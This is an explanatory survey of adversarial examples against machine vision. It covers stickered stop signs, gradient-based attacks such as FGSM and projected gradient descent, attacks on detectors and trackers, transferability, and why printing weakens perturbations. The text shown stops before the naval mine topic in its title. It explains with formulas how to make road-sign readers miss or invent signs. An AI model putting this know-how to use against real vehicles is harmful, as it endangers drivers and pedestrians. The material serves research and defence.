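# Adversarial examples against machine vision, from altered stop signs to naval mine detection

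## What an adversarial example is and how machine vision systems work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The usual illustration is a real stop sign that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered with black and white stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A passing driver would see a vandalised stop sign, but the neural network that the researchers had trained to name American road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45". The stickers are the perturbation, meaning the change made to an input or an object. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts the misread stop sign among the well-known failures of machine vision.

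The sign is an adversarial example because someone placed the stickers on it to make the model misread it. A model that misreads a sign because of snow or faded paint has made an ordinary error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition that covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whether or not it began as an input the model handled correctly. NIST and much of the research use a narrower definition, which also requires the altered input to stay close to an original. The wider definition suits physical objects better, because a poster that a car's vision system misclassifies as a road sign need not be a modified version of anything.

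### From the lens to the label

A camera turns a scene into a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A 32-by-32-pixel crop of a road sign is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which is the model's only input.

The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function (often one that sets negative values to zero) and hands the results to the next. Training fixes the weights, and they stay as they are when the model goes into use. The last layer produces one raw number for every label the model can give. A function called softmax then converts these raw numbers z into scores:

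softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The model outputs the label with the highest score. A model that gives one label to a whole image in this way is called a classifier.

A classifier's label doesn't show how close the scores behind it were. For the stickered stop sign seen from five feet away and straight ahead, Eykholt and colleagues' classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a score of 0.64 and the runner-up, Lane Ends, 0.11. From the same distance but 15 degrees to the side, Speed Limit 45 got 0.39 and Stop got 0.30. The second result was much closer, but a system that acts only on labels would treat the two views alike because both were labeled Speed Limit 45.

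To be used on a road, a classifier also has to be given a picture of a sign that has already been cropped and resized. Eykholt and colleagues did the cropping by hand. The classifier always picks a label from its list, in this case 17 kinds of sign, even if the picture contains no sign, because the list has no label for that.

### What an object detector adds

An object detector processes an image of the whole street, without a hand-made crop, and gives each object it finds a box, a label and a confidence score. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in YOLO v2, a widely used detector at the time. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each candidate, it predicts four numbers for the box's position and size, a box confidence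 (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object.

Nearly all of these candidates are useless, and the detector removes them in two steps. First, it multiplies each box's confidence by the probability of its most likely label and drops the box if the product is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector keeps a box with confidence 0.6 whose most likely label has probability 0.5, because the product is 0.30. If the confidence falls to 0.4, the product is 0.20 and the detector drops the box. Second, because several of the remaining boxes often cover the same object, non-max suppression keeps the strongest box in each heavily overlapping group and discards the rest. YOLO is called a one-stage detector because it makes all its predictions in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold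 an object and then classify each region, which takes longer.

The threshold allows errors that a classifier cannot make. In a hiding attack, the system misses an object that is there, and in an appearing attack, it reports an object that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses these names, while Eykholt and colleagues (2018) call much the same attacks "disappearance" and "creation". Hiding a stop sign is harder than making one appear, which takes only one box above the threshold. To hide the sign, an attacker must keep the stop-sign score of every candidate box below the threshold while the car approaches and the sign grows in the image and moves from one grid cell to another.

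Vision systems in moving vehicles usually add a tracking stage, which links the detections in successive video frames into a path for each object, partly to smooth over the detector's mistakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common arrangement in which the tracker starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a long run of misses. At 30 frames a second, the settings the paper takes from earlier work are 6 frames to start and 60 to drop. An attack that only blanks out detections must then succeed in every frame for two seconds, and Jia and colleagues put the success rate it needs at over 98%. If each frame were an independent trial, an attack that worked on 98% of frames would succeed on 60 in a row only about 30% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, however,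 so failures probably come in runs and the true requirement may be lower.

Tracking does not fully protect a system, however. Jia and colleagues also attacked the tracker, by making the detector report an existing object slightly to one side of its real position. The tracker then calculated a sideways motion and lost the object. On recorded driving video, altering three frames in a row was nearly always enough, whereas attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most a quarter of the time.

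Some cars remember a detected sign for longer than any tracker would. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial sign readers commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. They call this spatial memorization. It gives appearing attacks a further advantage over hiding attacks, because an appearing attack only has to succeed once to put a false sign into memory, while a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could have stored the real one.

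### Loss, gradients and which pixels to change

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the score given to the true label. A photograph of a stop sign that scores 0.9 for Stop has a loss of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the loss. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Training computes the slopes for the weights and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixels, using the same procedure as training, called backpropagation. A single run gives the slope for every pixel value in the image.

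Suppose the slope for the red value of some pixel is positive. Making that pixel a shade redder will then raise the loss, which is to say lower the score for Stop. Where the slope is negative, making it less red does the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

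Here x is the original image, y its true label, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value in the image moves up or down by the same small amount ε. Each change has little effect alone, but thousands of them push the score the same way. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and changes the pixels to lower it.

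A gradient is only reliable close to the point where it is measured, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, also took many steps of one brightness level each and recomputed the gradient after every step. This generally fooled the classifier more often and with finer perturbations. The same kind of calculation produces patches and stickers, but it confines the changes to one region and allows them to be large there.

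### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers who alter pixel values usually limit the total alteration, and the two most common limits use different measures. The original list of values is x, and the altered list is x′.

- The largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, goes by the name L∞ (read "L-infinity"). Every pixel may change, but none by more than the limit.
- The total squared change adds up (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all values. Its square root is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, called L2.

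Carlini and Wagner also use L0, the number of pixels altered. Typical L∞ limits are 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, the values tested in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 in their printing experiments because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. Carlini and Wagner made a standard classifier of everyday objects fail with even smaller changes, altering only the last binary digit of pixel values, a difference of one level out of 255.

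The usual measures of a perturbation's size do not describe a sticker well. In a colour image 224 pixels square, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 levels out of 255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 12. A sticker that covers a twentieth of the image and changes the values beneath it by 204 levels has an L2 size of about 69, and its largest single change is 25 times the limit of 8. Yet the sticker alters only a twentieth as many pixels. Hardly anyone would notice the first perturbation, and although everyone would notice the sticker, they would think nothing of it.

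Eykholt and colleagues designed their 2017 stickers to look like graffiti, and made them so visible because a camera may not register a very faint change. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a 2023 survey of more than 100 studies, Wang, Liu and colleagues concede that patches do not meet the original definition of an adversarial example. They replace its limit on pixel change with a measure of how natural the object looks to people. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued that few real attackers face such a limit, and that attackers more often need an input that keeps its content or arouses no suspicion.

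Human judgement is harder to measure than a pixel difference, and the right test depends on the attack. An altered stop sign should still look like a stop sign to people, because otherwise the attack has effectively removed the sign. An appearing attack, which makes a model detect a sign that isn't there, has the opposite requirement. If people also see a stop sign, the model has made no mistake. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this on human subjects. It found that 68% of those shown an earlier attack, whose images included the word STOP, took the object for a real stop sign, which largely disqualifies that attack. The figure for the paper's new attack was 21%.

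### What an attacker knows, wants and can touch

The gradient method as described needs the model's weights. An attack computed with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without that access can still build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Transfer happens often enough to be a threat, but it is unreliable.

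Researchers disagree about which of these describes a real attacker. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box tests partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's model closely enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues, who worked with commercially sold cars, hold that there is no generally effective way to do this for commercial sign readers, and they treat attacks transferred from publicly available models as the realistic case. White-box results are still useful as a test of the worst case, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker without access to its model could do to a particular car.

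Attackers also have different goals. A targeted attack aims to produce one specific wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Detectors are also subject to hiding and appearing attacks. Untargeted attacks are easier to achieve, and on a road they may be all an attacker needs, since reading a stop sign as a yield sign is already dangerous.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, distinguish logical access, the ability to change the model's input directly, from physical access, the ability to change only the sensor's surroundings. They study underwater sound, where an interfering signal has to travel through the sea to reach a detector, but the distinction applies equally to a camera and a road sign. Physical access is easier to obtain but harder to exploit,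 because a perturbation that is easy to create as data may be impossible to print, paint or play through a loudspeaker. An attacker with logical access to a car's camera feed has already broken into the vehicle's electronics and may have simpler ways to cause harm.

A physical attack, meaning one made through physical access, requires two stages beyond the calculation, which Wang, Liu and colleagues call manufacturing and re-sampling. Someone must first make the pattern, and the printer and paper limit its colours and sharpness. The sensor must then capture the pattern at a distance, at an angle and in lighting that the attacker does not control. Detail can be lost at either stage. An attacker with logical access can also fit a new perturbation to every frame, whereas a sticker has to work unchanged in all of them.

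### The discovery and the first printed attacks

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a label they chose, and found one for every image they tried. In one set of images, changes averaging less than two brightness levels out of 255 made the network label every image "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

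According to Kurakin and colleagues, all earlier work on neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed data straight into the model. In 2016 they printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. When they made the alterations with the fast gradient sign method, with a limit of 16 on the change to each pixel value, the classifier got 36% of the photographs right, against 80% for photographs of the unaltered images. They had not adjusted the alterations for the printer or the camera. The finer perturbations from many-step methods were less effective after printing and photography. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* later reported that purely digital attacks of both kinds stopped working once printed, while attacks that took printing and photography into account could reduce accuracy to zero.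 Also in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition systems with patterns printed on the frames of eyeglasses. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but could change those by any amount, as could later attacks that used stickers on road signs.

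## Theory and digital experiments on why small changes fool a network

In a digital experiment, researchers directly change the numbers that go into a model, so printing, camera lenses and weather can't alter the perturbation before it reaches the network. These experiments are easy to repeat and control, and most of what researchers know about why small changes fool a network comes from them.

### One step or many

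The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε set at 0.25. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average score of 0.976. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. Much smaller changes work on photographs. In the paper's best-known example, a change of about one brightness level made a network label a panda as a "gibbon".

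Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a many-step attack called projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start from a random image in which every value lies within ε of the original.
2. Take a gradient-sign step of size α, which is smaller than ε.
3. If any value has now moved further than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the projection, written Π.
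4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising. Then begin again from other random starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, ε is 8 and α is 2. The value can range from 112 to 128. If it is at 127 and the slope is positive, the step raises it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128.

Mądry and colleagues found that the attack reached similar losses from different starting points, even though a loss surface with 150,000 dimensions could have peaks anywhere. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed range, so a single photograph has a great many different adversarial examples, all about equally damaging. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would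 do much better. This is unproven, and a much more damaging example could exist where gradients don't lead.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes fool deep networks because the networks behave linearly, whereas researchers had earlier guessed that extreme non-linearity was the cause. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η changes its score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the perturbation raises the score by ε·m·n.

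A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, with some positive and some negative, and each input changes by one brightness level, 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the changes have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical movement is only about 0.015 because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The two perturbations are the same size by both the L∞ and L2 measures, but the first has 388 times the effect of the second.

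Suppose the score is the lead of Stop over the only other label. A lead of 2.9 gives Stop a probability of 0.95. The aligned perturbation lowers the lead by 5.9, to −3.0, and the probability falls to 0.05. The random perturbation would change the probability by less than 0.001.

Part of the evidence for this account is that such a crude attack works at all. The attack treats the network as linear, so it should fail on a highly curved one. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression, a model that really is linear up to its last step. The model told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, and the same one-step attack raised the error to 99%. As the arithmetic predicts, training a network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, and the network still misread at least 86% of the adversarial digits.

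This arithmetic is less general than it looks because it keeps the weights at 0.01 however many inputs there are. Doubling a photograph's resolution while keeping the same weights quadruples the perturbation's effect, but it also quadruples the effect of the photograph itself, so the attacker gains no relative advantage. High dimension helps the attacker only when a network's weights respond more strongly to the perturbation than to what is in the picture. Real networks also aren't linear within the allowed range of perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen in a linear model. Near-linearity therefore explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why training produces a network that responds to patterns nobody can see.

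### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network responds to patterns people cannot see because those patterns help it classify images correctly. Ordinary training teaches the network to use anything in the image that predicts the label, visible or not.

Their definitions cover a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust predicts the label well on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

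To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers built a training set that looks wrong to any person:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Use a standard network to compute a small perturbation that makes that network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered photograph "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it from scratch, and test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

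In one version, the researchers picked the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats and all cats birds.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

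CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed-rule figures are lower but provide stronger evidence, because in that version everything a person can see in the training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dog in an image labeled "cat" would call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned the right answers from the perturbations, so they must have carried information about what real cats look like to a network.

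The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, using an adversarially trained network to produce images containing mainly the features that network relied on. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on those images had some resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the data.

Two objections came soon after. Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the random-label accuracy comes from traces of robust features in the perturbations. This can't explain the fixed-rule result, where such features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data and others are faults of the network.

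Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a broader challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that if these patterns are real properties of cats and dogs, they should help any learning method, not only one that trains on labels. They made images that carried only non-robust features and gave them to several kinds of learner. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary photographs, while a diffusion model, which learns by restoring noisy images, kept 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, which weakens the original paper's claim that the features belong to the data. Road-sign classifiers remain vulnerable, because people normally train them with labels and they will therefore learn the shortcuts.

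### Too little data, or no way out

Networks might stop relying on fragile patterns if they saw more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple model in which this is provably true. The model has two classes in d dimensions, whose centres are mirror images of each other. Each example is its class's centre plus random noise. The researchers chose the noise level so that one training example is enough to classify unperturbed examples accurately. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a learner needs on the order of √d examples to resist L∞ perturbations.

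The reason is similar to the one in the linear example. A learner that averages its training examples gets the true centre plus some leftover noise in every coordinate. This noise does little harm on a fresh example, because its sign matches that of the new noise only about half the time, so the errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can push every coordinate in the direction of the leftover noise, which makes the small errors add up. With enough training examples, the leftover noise becomes too small for an attacker to exploit.

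Real data only partly fit this explanation. Networks trained on more images resist adversarial examples somewhat better, according to work that Veerabadran and colleagues review in a 2023 paper on human vision. But the perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues used helped a network classify new photographs, which leftover noise from a small sample would not do. CLIP also remains easy to fool, even though it was trained on a massive collection of captioned images.

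*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links adversarial examples to the errors a model makes on random noise. Suppose many noisy copies of a photograph are made by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every value, and a model mislabels 1% of them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half the copies lie within 2.33σ of a mislabelled image, in straight-line distance. The noise itself moves a 150,528-value image by about 388σ, so for at least half the copies, a directed change less than a hundredth the size of the noise is enough to produce an error. Ford and colleagues compared the theorem's ideal case with real networks and found distances of the same order. The nearest error they found was at 0.159 for one image, where the ideal case predicts 0.081, and at 0.189 for another, where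 it predicts 0.246.

The theorem applies to noisy copies of images, and only if the model sometimes misclassifies them. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result about the images themselves. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the result assumes that the images of a class are spread out, with a probability density that stays below a fixed bound everywhere. Under that assumption, as the number of dimensions grows, the probability approaches 1 that the model either misclassifies an image of that class or can be fooled by a small change to it. The intuition is that in a space of many dimensions, nearly all the points in a region that fills less than half the space lie close to the region's edge.

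Photographs of stop signs, however, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, nearly all of which look like television static. For data this tightly bunched, the density bound is enormous and the theorem guarantees little. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that the degree of bunching limits how robust any model can be, but this limit has to be measured for each kind of data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes an assumption about the network rather than the data, and proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. Training changes the weights greatly, so this is better evidence about the design of such networks than about trained ones.

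Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared real photographs of a class with the images a network assigns to that class. They collected images that a network scored above 0.9 for the class and estimated how many independent directions those images spread along. Real photographs of one class vary along roughly 20 directions. The images that a standard network confidently accepted varied along more than 130,000 of the available 150,528, and nearly all of these images looked like noise. If the images a network accepts as "cat" spread along almost every available direction, every picture of anything else must lie close to one of them.

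They then compared 18 networks with different degrees of resistance to attack. The more resistant a network was, the fewer directions its classes filled, but even in the most resistant one they filled about 250, while photographs of the same small size filled about 10. Part of this correlation may come from the method. The researchers found their images by starting from random noise and following the gradient upward until the score passed 0.9. When a network is easy to fool, the noise reaches that score after a small change, so the final images are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. The number of directions is therefore partly a measure of how far the noise had to move to reach the class.

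### Features stored on top of one another

Work since 2025 has looked for the cause inside the network. A layer with 512 outputs has only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to record thousands of features: edges, fur, red octagons, lettering. It can fit them in by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The price is interference. If the layer holds features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

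aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i.

In an ordinary image, only a few features are active, so the second term is small. An attacker can activate many features at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with "speed limit" by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each by 0.02, the reading for "speed limit" rises by 1 even though the image contains nothing resembling a speed limit sign.

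Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the crowding by changing how often each feature occurred, since rare features are easier to pack together. Vulnerability rose with crowding, apart from a dip where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. The effect also ran the other way, with adversarial training reducing the crowding. They could not change the crowding in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and showed only that more robust versions scored lower on an indirect measure of it.

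Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a formula for interference to predict the most damaging perturbation to a toy network. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbation. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. That network was purely linear, so linearity alone does not create the weakness when features don't have to share dimensions.

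Stevinson and colleagues got a more qualified result with image classifiers. When they narrowed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions, interference between the classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on classes that were neither its source nor its target. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. The narrow network was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy against 89%. A common training technique that keeps weights small produced similar crowding without a narrow layer, but only at strong settings. They say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. There is little reason to expect a network that recognizes 17 kinds of road sign to crowd its labels in the last layer, but it may still crowd the features in earlier layers, where nobody has yet run an equally clean test.

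These explanations are more compatible than their titles make them sound. Near-linearity lets small changes add up, and fragile but predictive patterns determine the direction of those changes. Superposition plausibly explains how a network comes to confuse one pattern with another. Of the three, the predictive-pattern explanation has the best direct evidence from real photographs. The inevitability theorems are the least useful for understanding road signs, because their assumptions fit photographs poorly.

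### Why an attack on one model works on another

Szegedy and colleagues had found that attacks transfer between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Such transfer would be expected if networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, but rare if each network's faults were accidents of its own training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original network.

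Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on the same kind of data from different random starting weights, and varied how the inputs occurred together. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features in its own way, and only 5% of attacks transferred between the two. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the pattern of co-occurrence left only one good arrangement of features, 98% did. Real road scenes have strong regularities of this kind, which would push separately built models towards similar arrangements.

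*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives a simpler geometric account. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where a model's answer changes from one label to another. An adversarial example transfers if it lies on the wrong side of both models' boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries of different models often lie very close together. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the perturbations that worked on both spanned about 25 independent directions. An attacker who pushes an image well past the first model's boundary therefore has a good chance of crossing the second's.

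An adversarial example made for one model will not always fool another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted attacks on photographs transferred readily, while targeted ones seldom did. Computing one perturbation against several models at once raised the targeted rate considerably, presumably because such a perturbation has to use what the models share. Some of the resulting images fooled a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict whether a given example would fool an unseen model, which is a problem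 for anyone who gets only one attempt and faces consequences for failing.

How closely the two models are related seems to matter more than how strong either one is. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared many pairs of models that separate real images from synthetic ones. Attacks transferred far more often between models that had started from the same pretrained network. According to the study, a low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker picked an unsuitable substitute. Likewise, a car that ignores an attack computed on a public model may still be vulnerable to one computed on a model more closely related to its own.

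Attacks computed on ordinary networks rarely fool adversarially trained ones, according to the experiments that *RobustBlack* (2024) reviews. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks become sensitive to the same parts of the image, even when their designs differ, while ordinary networks show almost no such overlap. A plain projected-gradient attack on one adversarially trained network then transferred to others about as well as a method built for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones for computing attacks. If many manufacturers adopted the same defence, one successful attack might work against all of them.

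### Do people fall for the same images?

If perturbations carry real information about classes, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten networks an added stage that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations against all ten at once. They allowed changes of up to 32 levels out of 255, which people can see, though a cat still looks like a cat. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked, for instance, whether each was a cat or a dog.

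People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. To check whether any smudge would make the pictures as hard to recognise, the researchers also tested pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. People made fewer mistakes on these than on pictures with the perturbation the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's class more often than chance.

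In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed nearly 400 people two versions of one picture side by side, one perturbed towards, say, cat and the other towards truck, and asked which looked more like a cat. The picture might show an omelette, so the visible content gave no help. With changes of 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose that version on 85.3%.

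Zhou and Firestone had earlier tested people on cruder images in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, and found that they could often guess which label a machine had given to static, textures and other images made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines was weak, came largely from educated guesses based on colour and similar cues, and fell to near chance under tighter controls. The side-by-side experiments avoid most of that objection because both pictures share the same visible content.

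So people do pick up some of the signal in the perturbations, which are not meaningless noise. But people give that signal very little weight when the real object is in plain view, while it determines a network's answer. These results do not show that human vision is robust, because the perturbations came from gradients of artificial networks, and nobody can compute gradients through a brain. Elsayed and colleagues leave open the possibility that people are just as vulnerable to perturbations that no one knows how to find.

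### From pixel values to a camera

The linear example also shows why an attacker who can alter only one object in the image has to make larger changes to get a large effect. If a road sign fills a fiftieth of the image, the attacker controls about 3,000 values instead of 150,528, and changing each by one level moves the score by 0.12 instead of 5.9. Changing each by 204 levels could move the score by about 24, but the pattern would be plain to see.

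Both figures assume that each change lands on the pixel whose weight it was meant for. If the camera's position shifts the pattern until its signs match the weights no better than chance, the 24 falls to about 0.4. Real networks tolerate some displacement, so the loss need not be that sudden. A control by Elsayed and colleagues still gives a fair measure of how much position matters. Their perturbations fooled two networks not used in the computation between 57% and 89% of the time, but changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of images when applied upside down.

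Elsayed and colleagues note that the famous panda perturbation is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. An attacker who has to work through a camera faces another limit. Even if a theorem proves that some image within a tiny distance fools the model, the attacker can't use that image unless some arrangement of paint and light would make the camera record it.

Digital results can also make a system look safer than it is. A network that withstands every change of up to 8 levels may still fail on objects that people have openly altered, such as signs with stickers, because the test does not cover them. Those are the altered objects that a system for reading road signs would encounter.

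## Experiments with printed signs, stickers and patches

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often printing and photographing a perturbed picture undoes the attack. They started with pictures that the classifier labeled correctly when unaltered and incorrectly when perturbed. They defined the destruction rate as the share of these pictures that the classifier labeled correctly again after the perturbed versions were printed and photographed.

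### What printing, distance and light do to a perturbation

The researchers took the photographs in ordinary indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at the paper, and software straightened and cropped each picture. Many attacks failed even under these mild conditions. The table gives the destruction rates for a single gradient-sign step, for many small steps, and for many small steps towards the label the classifier had scored lowest for that picture.

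| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | One step | Many steps | Many steps, lowest-scored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Each experiment used about a hundred pictures, so small differences mean little, but the fainter and more elaborate perturbations generally survived less often. The researchers also tried selecting only pictures whose perturbed versions had fooled the classifier with a score of at least 0.8. For the many-step attack with a limit of 16, this raised the destruction rate from 40% to 60%, although one would expect such confident errors to be the sturdiest. These errors seem to have depended on details too fine to survive the printer and the camera.

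Kurakin and colleagues applied simple changes one at a time to 1,000 digital images to see which part of the process destroyed the attacks. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary many-step attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the many-step attacks. Brightening an image adds about the same amount to every pixel, so the differences between neighbouring pixels remain. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so if an attack raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers the next by 16, the two changes cancel out.

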